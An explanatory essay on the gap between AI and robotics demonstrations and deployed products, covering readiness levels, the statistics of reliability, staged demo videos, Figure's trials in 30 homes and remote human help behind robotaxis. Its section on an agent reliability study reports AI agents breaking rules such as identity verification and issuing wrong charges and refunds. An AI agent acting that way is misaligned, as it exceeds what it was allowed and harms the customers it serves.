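# Laboratory demonstrations and deployed AI products: how to tell them apart and what each means for forecasts

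## From demonstration to general use: the stages defined

In a technology demonstration, live or recorded, a machine or program performs a task at least once under conditions its makers chose. A deployed product performs the task repeatedly, for people who depend on it, at a cost somebody will pay. Several steps lie between the two, and a project can stall at any of them. The distinction matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics because a film of a robot, a factory trial and a product launch support different conclusions about what comes next.

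### One task, followed through

Suppose a company wants to sell a robot that tidies homes. It furnishes a mock living room, scatters toys and mugs over the floor, and films the robot putting everything away. The film is a demonstration. If it wasn't faked, it shows that this robot has tidied this room at least once, but it doesn't show how many attempts came before or how the robot would manage in someone else's home.

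The engineers will also have a prototype, a working version that they built to learn whether and how the design works. It serves no customers, and it may be the same machine that appears in the film. The company keeps only its best run for the film, but in prototype testing the engineers log every run, including the failures. They also deliberately make the room harder for the machine, with a dark rug or a glass table, so they learn where the design breaks.

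Next the company lends robots to thirty families for three months. This is a pilot, which is a trial in a real workplace or with real users. A pilot is limited in time, place or task, and nobody has yet decided whether it will continue. The company learns how the robot copes with rooms the company did not arrange, where there are dogs and wet towels on the stairs, and whether the families still use the robot in the tenth week.

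Operational deployment begins when users can rely on the robot as a continuing service, under stated conditions such as single-floor flats without pets, and without the company's staff standing by each machine. A household that has cancelled its cleaner depends on the robot, so if it breaks down just before guests arrive, the flat will still be dirty. Deployment shows that people continue to depend on the robot, which testing in the company's own rooms could not have shown.

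Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of such decisions through society. Ten thousand enthusiasts could keep the tidying service running for years. If a fifth of all households had the robot, that would also show that people with no interest in robots find it worth the price and the trouble.

Five tests separate the stages that come before wide adoption.

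| Test | Demonstration | Prototype | Pilot | Operational deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the conditions? | The maker | The maker, who varies them to find faults | The host, within agreed limits | The user, within the stated operating conditions |
| Who bears the cost of a failure? | The maker, who can try again | The maker, who wants to see it | Mostly the maker; the host keeps a fallback | The user, who was counting on the result |
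| Who pays? | The maker | The maker | The maker, or the host from a trial budget | A customer, or a sponsor such as an advertiser, as a regular expense |
| Do staff stand by each unit? | Usually | Yes | Often | No |
| What happens if nobody decides anything? | The showing is over | Testing stops when the money does | The trial ends on its date | The service goes on |

When the answers fall in different columns, the last two rows should count most. Payment is a weaker sign, because many dependable services are free to use and some companies pay for trials out of curiosity.

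Managers of business software use similar stages. In INFORMS's *AI That Actually Ships* (2026), an article for a professional society of operations researchers, Ram Kumar Nimmakayala puts every company AI project into one of three states: prototype, pilot or production. To leave a state, a project must have measured value with real users, evidence of use, an approved path for its data, a named owner after launch, a rehearsed way of switching back, and a completed risk review. A system in production also needs continuous monitoring of its uptime, the quality of its output and its cost against its results. Without that monitoring, Nimmakayala calls it "an unmanaged experiment". This is a practitioner's advice, and he gives no figures on how many projects move from each state to the next. The list is useful here because an outsider could ask a company to show each item on it.

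### Readiness levels

Engineers at NASA needed a finer scale because mission planners have to know how much work remains on each part of a spacecraft. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion* traces the scale to the agency's headquarters in the 1980s and describes a technology readiness level, at its most basic, as a record of how a system or component has performed so far. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* gives an exit criterion for each of the nine levels, from a peer-reviewed publication at level 1 to documented results of an actual mission at level 9. GAO, the US government's audit office, places laboratory demonstrations around level 4 in its *Technology Readiness Levels*.

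*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapted the scale to programs that learn their behaviour from data, and added a level 0 for purely theoretical work. Levels with the same number in the two versions do not match exactly.

| Level | NASA | Lavin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Ideas and mathematics, often without data |
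| 1 | Researchers observe and report basic principles | Small experiments on sample data |
| 2 | They formulate a concept or application | Proof of principle in simulated conditions |
| 3 | Analysis and experiment support the critical function | Prototype-quality code |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | Proof of concept on real data |
| 5 | Components work together in a relevant environment | Handover from researchers to product teams |
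| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | Product-quality code for particular uses |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | Integration into existing production systems |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | The finished system works under expected conditions |
| 9 | The system succeeds in an actual mission | Deployment, with continuous monitoring |

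The tidying robot in its mock living room would sit somewhere from level 4 to level 6, depending on how complete the machine is and how closely the room resembles a home. Use by the thirty families would bring it to level 7, or to level 8 if they received the final design. Level 9 corresponds loosely to the start of operational deployment. A space probe reaches that level with one successful mission, but working for one customer establishes very little about a household robot. The scale has no higher level for a product that many people buy.

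Assigning a level takes judgement, partly because NASA's own wording has been unclear. A "relevant environment" is one that reproduces the conditions that matter to a given use, and engineers disagree about which those are. An older NASA chart, *Technology Readiness Levels*, places a prototype working in a relevant environment at level 6. The agency's newer table uses "operational environment" in the definition but "relevant environment" in the accompanying description, which blurs the line between levels 6 and 7. In slides on the history of the scale, NASA (2023) acknowledged that the definitions had been unclear and open to different readings. A working group took up the problem in 2014, and the agency published a best-practice guide in 2020–21. A company's claim to have reached "level 7" therefore needs to come with a description of the test.

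The machine-learning version differs most from NASA's in how it treats data and change. At level 4 a team must move from sample or simulated data to real data from the intended use, and Lavin and colleagues report that the gap between clean research data and noisy real data becomes apparent at this stage. Projects often end at level 5, the handover to the product team, because managers struggle to commit money to the next steps. At level 8 the team can run the model in "shadow mode", on live inputs but with no effect on users. After deployment at level 9, any change to a component sends the system back to level 7 or earlier, since even a small improvement can have side effects elsewhere. The support for the framework comes from its authors' own projects, so it is better read as a careful account of good practice than as a tested theory. Still, the rule about changes is awkward for the many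 AI products that receive new models every few months, because a record of reliable service applies only to the version that was in use at the time.

### Why a level needs its operating conditions

NASA describes rating a technology as "determining what was demonstrated and under what conditions it was demonstrated". It therefore lowers a flight-proven system from level 9 to level 5 when engineers move it into a new design or environment, at least until analysis shows that the old and new situations are close. It also treats a system as only as ready as its least ready part. Suppose the tidying robot has wheels from a warehouse machine, a gripper from a car factory and a newly trained program for deciding what counts as rubbish. The wheels and gripper lose their high ratings when they are used in a home, and even if they kept them, the new program would hold down the rating of the whole robot.

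The same holds for software alone. Lavin and colleagues give a sample record for a program that sorts images of brain tissue, with an accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. The record places the program at level 4 and lists the assumption that images in use come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. It also includes a warning that a change of imaging source means retraining the full model, so a hospital with a different scanner could not rely on the 97% figure.

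Definitions of driving automation include the operating conditions. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task. At level 3, a person must stay ready to take over on request. At level 4, nobody needs to be ready because the system deals with its own failures, for instance by pulling over and stopping. This holds only within the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for. A level 5 system would have no such limits.

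So "level 4" is only a partial description. A shuttle that circles a business park at walking pace on dry afternoons can be level 4, and so can a taxi that crosses a whole city at night in the rain. The level reflects what the maker designed the system to do, not how far it has been deployed or how often it errs, so an experimental car with an engineer at the wheel may have a level 4 system. Misunderstanding was common enough that SAE International revised the text. Its *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer line between levels 3 and 4 first among the changes, along with new terms for remote support.

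### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Readiness levels describe a system and its tests, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, start with the society that might adopt it. In their essay on AI as a "normal technology", they borrow three terms from the study of how new technologies spread. Invention is creating a new method or capability, innovation is making useful products from it, and diffusion is its spread into wide use. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law: building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

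Demonstrations of a new method, and the prototypes behind them, belong mostly to invention. Innovation covers prototypes built for a particular use, then pilots, then the start of operational deployment. Adoption belongs to diffusion. The match is imperfect, since a company can demonstrate a finished product just before launch, and a firm that hosts a pilot has already taken a small step towards adoption.

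In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan divides the sequence further and pairs each part with a measure. Benchmarks, which are standard tests, measure capabilities. Uplift studies, which he proposes for products, compare how people perform with and without the tool. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the later adaptation of firms, laws and habits. His example of a mismatch is the news that an AI model can pass the bar exam, when lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also predicts that diffusion will be slow because firms must first build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. One can use the three terms without accepting that prediction.

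### Hard cases

A company that gives a few hundred vetted people free rides in driverless cars in one suburb is running a pilot. The service resembles a deployed product in that no employee sits in the car and the riders choose where to go. But the company picked the riders, covers the whole cost, and has not promised that the service will still run next spring. The vetting matters more than the free rides, because picked riders may be unusually patient and may live where the cars do best. The rides are still strong evidence that the cars can drive without an employee inside.

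The reverse case is a taxi service that anyone may hail and everyone pays for, but with an employee in the front of each car as a safety monitor who can stop it or take over. The passengers have a real taxi service, but the driving system is still in a pilot because staff stand by in every car, and an observer cannot tell how many trips would have gone wrong without them. Remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a car that keeps control of its own movements, does not by itself make the system a pilot, provided the advisers are not watching each car individually.

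A chatbot can go from the laboratory to wide use quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Staff did not stand by for each conversation, and the service kept running by default, so it was in operational deployment as a general conversation tool almost at once. It may be at a different stage for a particular task. A law firm that is trying it out on contracts, with a lawyer checking every line, is running a pilot. Rapid release is also a poor guide to how much people use a capability. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion" and note that, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use then rose sharply when OpenAI began to switch models automatically for the user.

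Developers also release models as a "preview", but the label is weak evidence of which stage a model has reached. If the provider may change or withdraw the model at short notice, and a careful business would keep an alternative ready, the preview is a pilot, even when customers pay for each use. If anyone can use it, it runs for years and businesses depend on it, it is in operational deployment, whatever the provider calls it. When a preview is limited to a few selected organisations, everyone else has evidence that the model exists but cannot buy it.

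### Three questions for a forecaster

A forecast about the tidying robot could address any of three questions. The first is whether some robot will tidy an unfamiliar living room, unaided, by a given date. A demonstration can settle this if outsiders can check the conditions. The second is whether an ordinary household will be able to buy a robot that reliably does the job every week with no technician nearby. Only a record of operational deployment, including the operating conditions, can settle this. The third is what share of households will have one and how often they will run it. This requires counts of users and of use, which could be low even for a perfect robot if it cost as much as a car.

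People can make two opposite errors when they answer one of these questions with evidence about another. One is to see the film, mistake the demonstration for a product, and expect the robot in shops next year. The other is to find no such robot in shops and conclude that the field has made no progress, when the engineers may have gone from making it work in one tidy room to making it work in a hundred.

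## What a successful demonstration proves about reliability

Suppose the film of the tidying robot shows a real robot in one unbroken shot, with nobody steering it from the next room. The viewer still can't tell how reliable the robot is, meaning how often it succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task under its operating conditions. Simple arithmetic shows how much more evidence a buyer would need.

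### Picked takes and staged films

If a robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its makers therefore have an 89% chance of filming at least one success in ten attempts. Even if the robot succeeds only 5% of the time, they have a 92% chance of filming at least one success in fifty attempts.

A film with an unknown number of takes hardly helps a viewer tell a good robot from a poor one. Over ten takes, a robot with a 90% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once, but one with a 20% success rate still has an 89% chance. The better robot is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to produce a successful film. If the company announces a single attempt in advance and makes it in front of an audience, the better robot is 4.5 times as likely to succeed (90% against 20%). The live showing is much better evidence, even if the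 robot does exactly the same thing on both occasions.

Some demonstration videos also misrepresent what happened. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving through California streets and parking itself, with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a 2022 deposition that the team had made a 3D map of the route beforehand and that drivers had taken over during test runs. A test car had also hit a fence while the team was trying to show it parking without a driver. He said the video portrayed what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could get in 2016.

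Google's video of December 2023 appeared to show its Gemini model talking aloud, in real time, about drawings and hand gestures. Google's staff had actually given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. The video's description mentioned shortened answers and reduced delays, but viewers could not have guessed from it that the model was given still frames and typed prompts. The live spoken conversation never took place, so the video misled people about the task itself, whereas Tesla's misled them mainly about the operating conditions, since the car apparently did drive the route.

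### How many successes are enough

A more open company might show every run. Suppose its robot tidies the room 30 times without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence limit is the failure rate at which that chance is only 5%, which for 30 runs is 9.5%. Statisticians often approximate this limit as 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The limit is therefore about 10% after 30 runs without a failure, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. The shortcut is inaccurate for very small *n*, but the full formula still works and gives a limit of 95% after a single success.

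The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and take place in conditions like those in which people will use the robot. Thirty runs in one flat on one afternoon may provide little more evidence than a single run about how the robot will perform in other people's flats.

When failures are rare and terrible, the amount of testing required becomes enormous. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Its benchmark was the death rate for human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 (more exactly 2.996) by 1.09 and multiplying by 100 million gives 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. The cars would have to cover that distance without a single death, which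 would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, because human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance. To have an even chance, the car would need to be more than four times as safe. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below some limit, would take around 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that proving safety by driving alone could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what one wants to show.

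The arithmetic behind such statements is sound on its own assumptions, though the website Driverless Future calls the statements untenable and blames errors in the statistical argument. The useful objections are to the assumptions. Lorenzo Strigini, in a defence quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, points out that the argument assumes an unchanging system, used in an unchanging way, with accident-free driving as the only evidence.

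Engineers can also measure safety by counting events more common than deaths. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, about a seventieth of the distance required for deaths. Proxies such as hard braking and near misses are even more common. But a proxy helps only if it is related to deaths in the same way for machines as for people. A car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions and still occasionally make a strange mistake at high speed.

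Simulation also shortens the wait, because in one day engineers can simulate a child stepping out from behind a van thousands of times, with small changes. But they can't easily simulate a hazard that nobody has thought of, and a simulated camera may not fail as a real one does. Using simulation is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test-driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence. Their result still means that a company can't cite a few million uneventful miles as proof that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

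### Long tasks and compounding errors

Most useful jobs have many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds only 36% of the time.

Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reports that in January 2026 a humanoid robot made by Figure, a Californian company, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes this as probably the longest and most complex task that a humanoid robot had completed autonomously. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed 54% of the time, and at 95% per action it would succeed only 4% of the time. For the sequence to succeed nine times in ten, each action would need to succeed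 about 99.8% of the time.

A long successful sequence is better evidence of reliability than a short one. If Figure had made exactly one attempt and succeeded, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the average action worked at least 95% of the time. Picking up a single mug would support a much weaker conclusion. Retakes weaken the evidence. A robot that succeeds at 95% of actions would need about 23 takes on average to complete the sequence once, and would have a 59% chance of completing it at least once in 20 takes.

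Real errors aren't independent, and a system that notices its errors can recover from them. Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of success at each step and gets one more try after each failure. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of completing a 20-step job rises from 36% to 95%. So it's worth watching a demonstration film for what the robot does after it drops something, though makers tend to cut that footage.

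Task length also affects the reliability of AI software. METR, a research organisation, records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, then has an AI model try the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR's first estimates were about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. METR has since measured much longer horizons for newer models, so these figures are useful only for showing the size of the gap between the two horizons.

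That gap is larger than compounding alone would produce. If the model had the same risk of failure in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. It was about an eleventh, so the model must also have been failing at some fairly short tasks. The model failed half the time at the "nearly five hours" in the headlines, and someone who planned to use its work unchecked would care more about the 27-minute horizon at 80%, or an even stricter one.

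### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, calls the progress from a working demonstration to a dependable product a "march of nines". In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he counts a demo that works 90% of the time as the first nine, 99% as the second and 99.9% as the third, and says each one takes "a constant amount of work". If he is right, a team that needed two years to reach 90% should expect to spend another six getting to 99.99%, even though the product would look nearly finished to an outsider for most of that time.

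Whether each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work depends on why the system fails. Suppose a robot fails in about 10% of its runs. Nine faults spoil 1% of runs each, another nine spoil 0.1% each, and nine more spoil 0.01% each. Fixing the nine most common faults brings the failure rate down to about 1%, and fixing the next nine brings it down to about 0.1%. Each extra nine of reliability therefore takes nine repairs, which matches Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work.

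But the same totals could come from a different mixture: nine faults at 1%, ninety at 0.01% and nine hundred at 0.0001%. The successive nines would then take nine, ninety and nine hundred repairs. Streets and homes seem closer to this pattern because they contain so many rare situations. However, a better training method can remove hundreds of faults at once, so a later nine could take less work than an earlier one. Karpathy's rule of thumb comes from experience, not measurement, and could overestimate or underestimate the work needed for later nines.

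The time needed to check reliability grows predictably, at least for a team that relies on test runs alone. By the rule of three, confirming 99% reliability takes 300 runs without a failure, 99.9% takes 3,000 and 99.99% takes 30,000. At ten minutes a run, that is 50, 500 and 5,000 hours. A company with a thousand machines in service can log 5,000 hours in an afternoon, while one with a single prototype may never reach that total.

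### The same task, five times

Researchers have begun to measure reliability separately from average success in AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics.

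Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar path and using similar resources, when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it can handle a rephrased instruction, a renamed data field or a tool that stops responding. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, so users know which answers to check. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

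The measure of consistent results shows how reliability differs from accuracy. The researchers double an agent's success rate on one task, subtract one and square the result. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because a user can predict the outcome. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

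Rabanser and colleagues also contrast the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds with the chance that all of them do. If an agent has an 80% success rate, someone who films five runs has a 99.97% chance of recording at least one success, while a customer who needs the job done every day of the working week has a 33% chance of the agent succeeding all five times.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 models to mid-2026 ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of 165 tasks required web browsing and file handling. The other simulated an airline's customer service and used only 26 of its 50 original tasks, because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

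Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any on the web tasks. Agents that solved a task once often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when a request was reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a problem. Recent models did state their confidence more accurately and break far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

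The overall score depends on choices that others might make differently. It gives weight to taking the same path each time, which an auditor may want but many customers would not notice, and it leaves out safety, where the newest models did best. The evidence is also narrow, covering two sets of tasks with one agent design for each. The published version corrects an error in an earlier preprint's consistency calculation, so figures from that preprint need care. Still, the choice of weights is unlikely to explain the basic finding that accuracy rose much faster than consistency. The practical importance of this finding depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable otherwise.

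### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Robot makers rarely publish their failures, so Figure's trials of September 2026 are unusually informative. The company's founder, Brett Adcock, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test whether its robot could work in unfamiliar homes, and he posted four hours of footage (Adcock, 2026). The robot ran a new model, Helix 2.5, and had to put away toys, fold towels and make a bed.

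According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the grading rules before the trials began and had the runs assessed blind. The robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with a minute for each toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel, and a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. Runs earned no partial credit, and a run failed if a person had to step in for safety.

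The robot had been trained on the chores, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were all new to it. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), Figure first trained a common model on Index, its collection of recorded human behaviour. It then trained a separate version for each chore on data from other places and kept that version unchanged in all 30 homes. The comparison model had the same design and chore data but was not trained on Index. The counts below come from Figure's chart, and the ranges are simple 95% intervals calculated from them.

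| Chore | Without Index | Helix 2.5 | Range for Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54–70% |
| Put away all toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 32–48% |
| Make the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 59–75% |
| All chores | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | 52–61% |

Figure's text gives 9% for the comparison model, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%. The discrepancy is minor compared with the jump to 56%, which is far too large to be due to chance. Training on Index was the only planned difference, so the trials are good evidence that it helped.

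The ranges are probably too narrow, though. They treat all 420 runs as independent, but each home had 14 runs on average, and a cramped bedroom or a slippery table would affect several of them. If runs in the same home are even modestly correlated (0.1), the overall range widens to about 49–64%. The 30 homes were also rentals in a single region that Figure chose itself. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes the homes in the footage as still looking like 30 well-lit show flats.

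The score for toys is low partly because the chance of failure compounds over many toys. If each toy were an independent step, a 40% success rate for about 14 toys would mean nearly 94% per toy. The same calculation gives 89% per towel for four towels, so the robot may well be better at handling one toy than one towel, even though it finished the towels more often. If the three chores were also independent, the robot would complete all of them on one visit about one time in six.

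Two competitors criticised the results. Tony Zhao, co-founder of the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work needs both generalisation and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failures. His own company reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, but 极客公园 warns against a direct comparison because each of those attempts involved a single garment. Nikolai Ensslen, who develops humanoid robots, took the results as proof that robots trained by imitation cannot generalise. He counts a system as generalising only if it works every time in a new place. He is right by that definition, but it ignores the difference between 8% and 56%, which is the main thing the trials measured.

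Figure also reports that its model's errors in predicting movements shrank steadily as the company increased the Index data up to eightfold. This gives some reason to expect further gains. But these errors don't directly measure how often the robot fails at a chore, so nobody can yet tell from them how much data it would take to raise the success rate from 56% to 99%.

All of these numbers come from Figure. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. Outsiders can study examples in the footage but probably can't recount the successes, because four hours at normal speed would leave only 34 seconds for each of the 420 runs. The modest success rate of 56% makes the report somewhat more believable, since a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to choose such a low number. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes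 robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

### What to ask of any video

Most demonstrations come with far less information than this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assesses robots on their success rate and types of failure, their speed relative to a person, their cost and constraints, and how well they transfer to new places and objects. Together with the cases above, that suggests the following questions for any film of a robot or an AI program:

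- How many attempts did the makers record, and did they decide in advance which one to publish?
- Is it one continuous shot at normal speed, with the original sound and the actual inputs?
- Did anyone control, prompt or correct the system from outside the picture?
- Had the system trained in this place, or with these objects?
- Who set up the scene, and could a visitor have rearranged it?
- What counted as success, and who judged it?
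- How does the system fail, and can it recover without help?
- How long would a person take, and what does each attempt cost?
- Can an outsider repeat the test?

A company that says how many attempts its filmed demonstration took has given more useful evidence than most such films contain. If it answers no questions about the demonstration, viewers should assume it selected a favourable result, which is normal in advertising and doesn't require dishonesty.

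### What one success does establish

One genuine success disproves the claim that a machine cannot do something, even if it was the best of a hundred takes. If Figure's account is accurate, a humanoid robot can make a bed in a home without first collecting data there. This would be true even if the robot had succeeded only once in 420 attempts.

A successful demonstration shows only that a system can do a task under the conditions of that demonstration. Tesla's 2016 drive followed streets the team had mapped, so it didn't show that the car could manage unmapped ones. Google's video left open whether Gemini could follow live footage, because the model had received only still images.

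A genuine first success shows that no necessary part is missing altogether, such as a strong enough hand or a good enough way to recognise a pillow. The forecast can then concentrate on how fast the success rate is rising, which requires a second test under the same rules. If Figure repeated its test in a year, in 30 new homes and with 140 attempts at each chore, the change from the 56% success rate would help forecasters date the arrival of a useful household robot much more than another film of a robot tidying a living room.

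## Human work behind systems that appear autonomous

In its trials in 30 homes, Figure counted a run as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Companies that sell a service tend to count assisted runs as successes. If a distant employee guides a stuck driverless taxi past a fallen branch, the passenger arrives and the company records a completed trip. Customers may therefore see a fully automatic service when people are doing some or all of the work. Whether this should change a forecast depends on what those people do, how often they do it, and whether their share of the work shrinks as the service grows.

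### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who starts the contact? | Who controls the movement? | How fast must the human react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor, in or beside the machine | The monitor, who watches all the time | The machine, until the monitor stops it or takes over | Within about a second |
| Chase car, with staff who follow the vehicle | The staff, who watch from behind | The machine, though the staff may be able to trigger a stop | Within seconds to prevent harm, or minutes to recover a stuck vehicle |
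| Teleoperation | Either side | The distant human | Continuously, and within a fraction of a second at normal speed |
| Remote assistance | Usually the machine | The machine | Within seconds or minutes, because the machine should be safe while it waits |
| People who do the task out of sight | The service, which passes them each job | The human, who does the job itself | As fast as the customer expects |

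All five can look the same on film, but they would behave differently if the staff left. Taxis with safety monitors or chase cars would keep driving with nobody to catch their mistakes. A teleoperated robot would stop at once. Taxis with remote assistance would stop one by one, as each met a situation it couldn't resolve. A shopping app with hidden workers would keep taking orders but deliver nothing.

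The arrangements also differ in labour cost. A safety monitor or a chase car requires at least one worker per vehicle, so neither saves labour compared with an ordinary taxi. Teleoperation saves labour only if each machine needs its operator for a small part of the day. With remote assistance, one person can serve dozens of machines.

A company may use several kinds of human support at once. Roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had an employee in the front passenger seat during 2025. Tesla also had remote staff who could advise the cars and, in rare cases, drive them.

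### How much help Waymo's cars get

The best public figures come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its post *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time. Waymo then had 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides.

California provides a count of the times cars stop and need help. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state, gave 4.08 million rides and had 161,824 remote assistance stops. That is about 4 stops per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

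| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per agent on duty | 43 | Counts the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or under repair |
| Miles per hour of an agent's work | 340 | Leaves out every other kind of staff |
| Rides per hour of an agent's work | 34 | As above |
| Miles per stop | 206 | Leaves out help that didn't involve a long enough stop |
| Rides per stop | 25 | Includes stops by empty cars |

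The figure of 43 vehicles per agent overstates each agent's load because not all the vehicles are moving at once. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 miles an hour. If moving cars average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. The number of miles driven for each hour of agents' work doesn't depend on that assumed speed. Keeping 70 desks staffed day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so each hour of work supports about 340 miles of driving, compared with 15 miles for a taxi driver who averages 15 miles per hour.

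Nearly 48% of the miles in that quarter had no rider aboard, so the 4% figure is not the share of passengers who sit through a stop. If stops were spread evenly over all miles, a passenger would experience one in about 1 of every 48 rides.

The larger uncertainty is what counts as a stop. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, requires companies to report "stoppage events", in which a stopped car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Fleet totals include stops of 30 seconds or more, and detailed incident reports cover those of two minutes or more. The count of 161,824 stops probably follows the 30-second rule, though Hubbard doesn't give the definition. If so, the count omits shorter stops and any advice a car received while moving. It may also include some stops where the car would have resumed driving without help, since Waymo argues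 that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the help was necessary.

Requests for help are more common than stops. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo says that its cars contact an agent in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, and that the "vast majority" of requests resolve before the agent answers. Agents also do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

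Brooks writes that robotaxis are believed to need human help every few miles, but gives no source. The staffing figures don't rule this out. One request every five miles would produce 800,000 requests a week, or 68 for each hour an agent works. An agent could manage that if most requests needed no answer and the rest took seconds, as Waymo describes. At California's rate of long stops, an agent would handle fewer than two an hour. The published numbers therefore don't show whether agents are busy nearly all the time or mostly waiting.

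### What seven companies told a senator

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven developers of self-driving vehicles (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) with 14 questions about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, sets out the answers. Its main finding is that all seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles.

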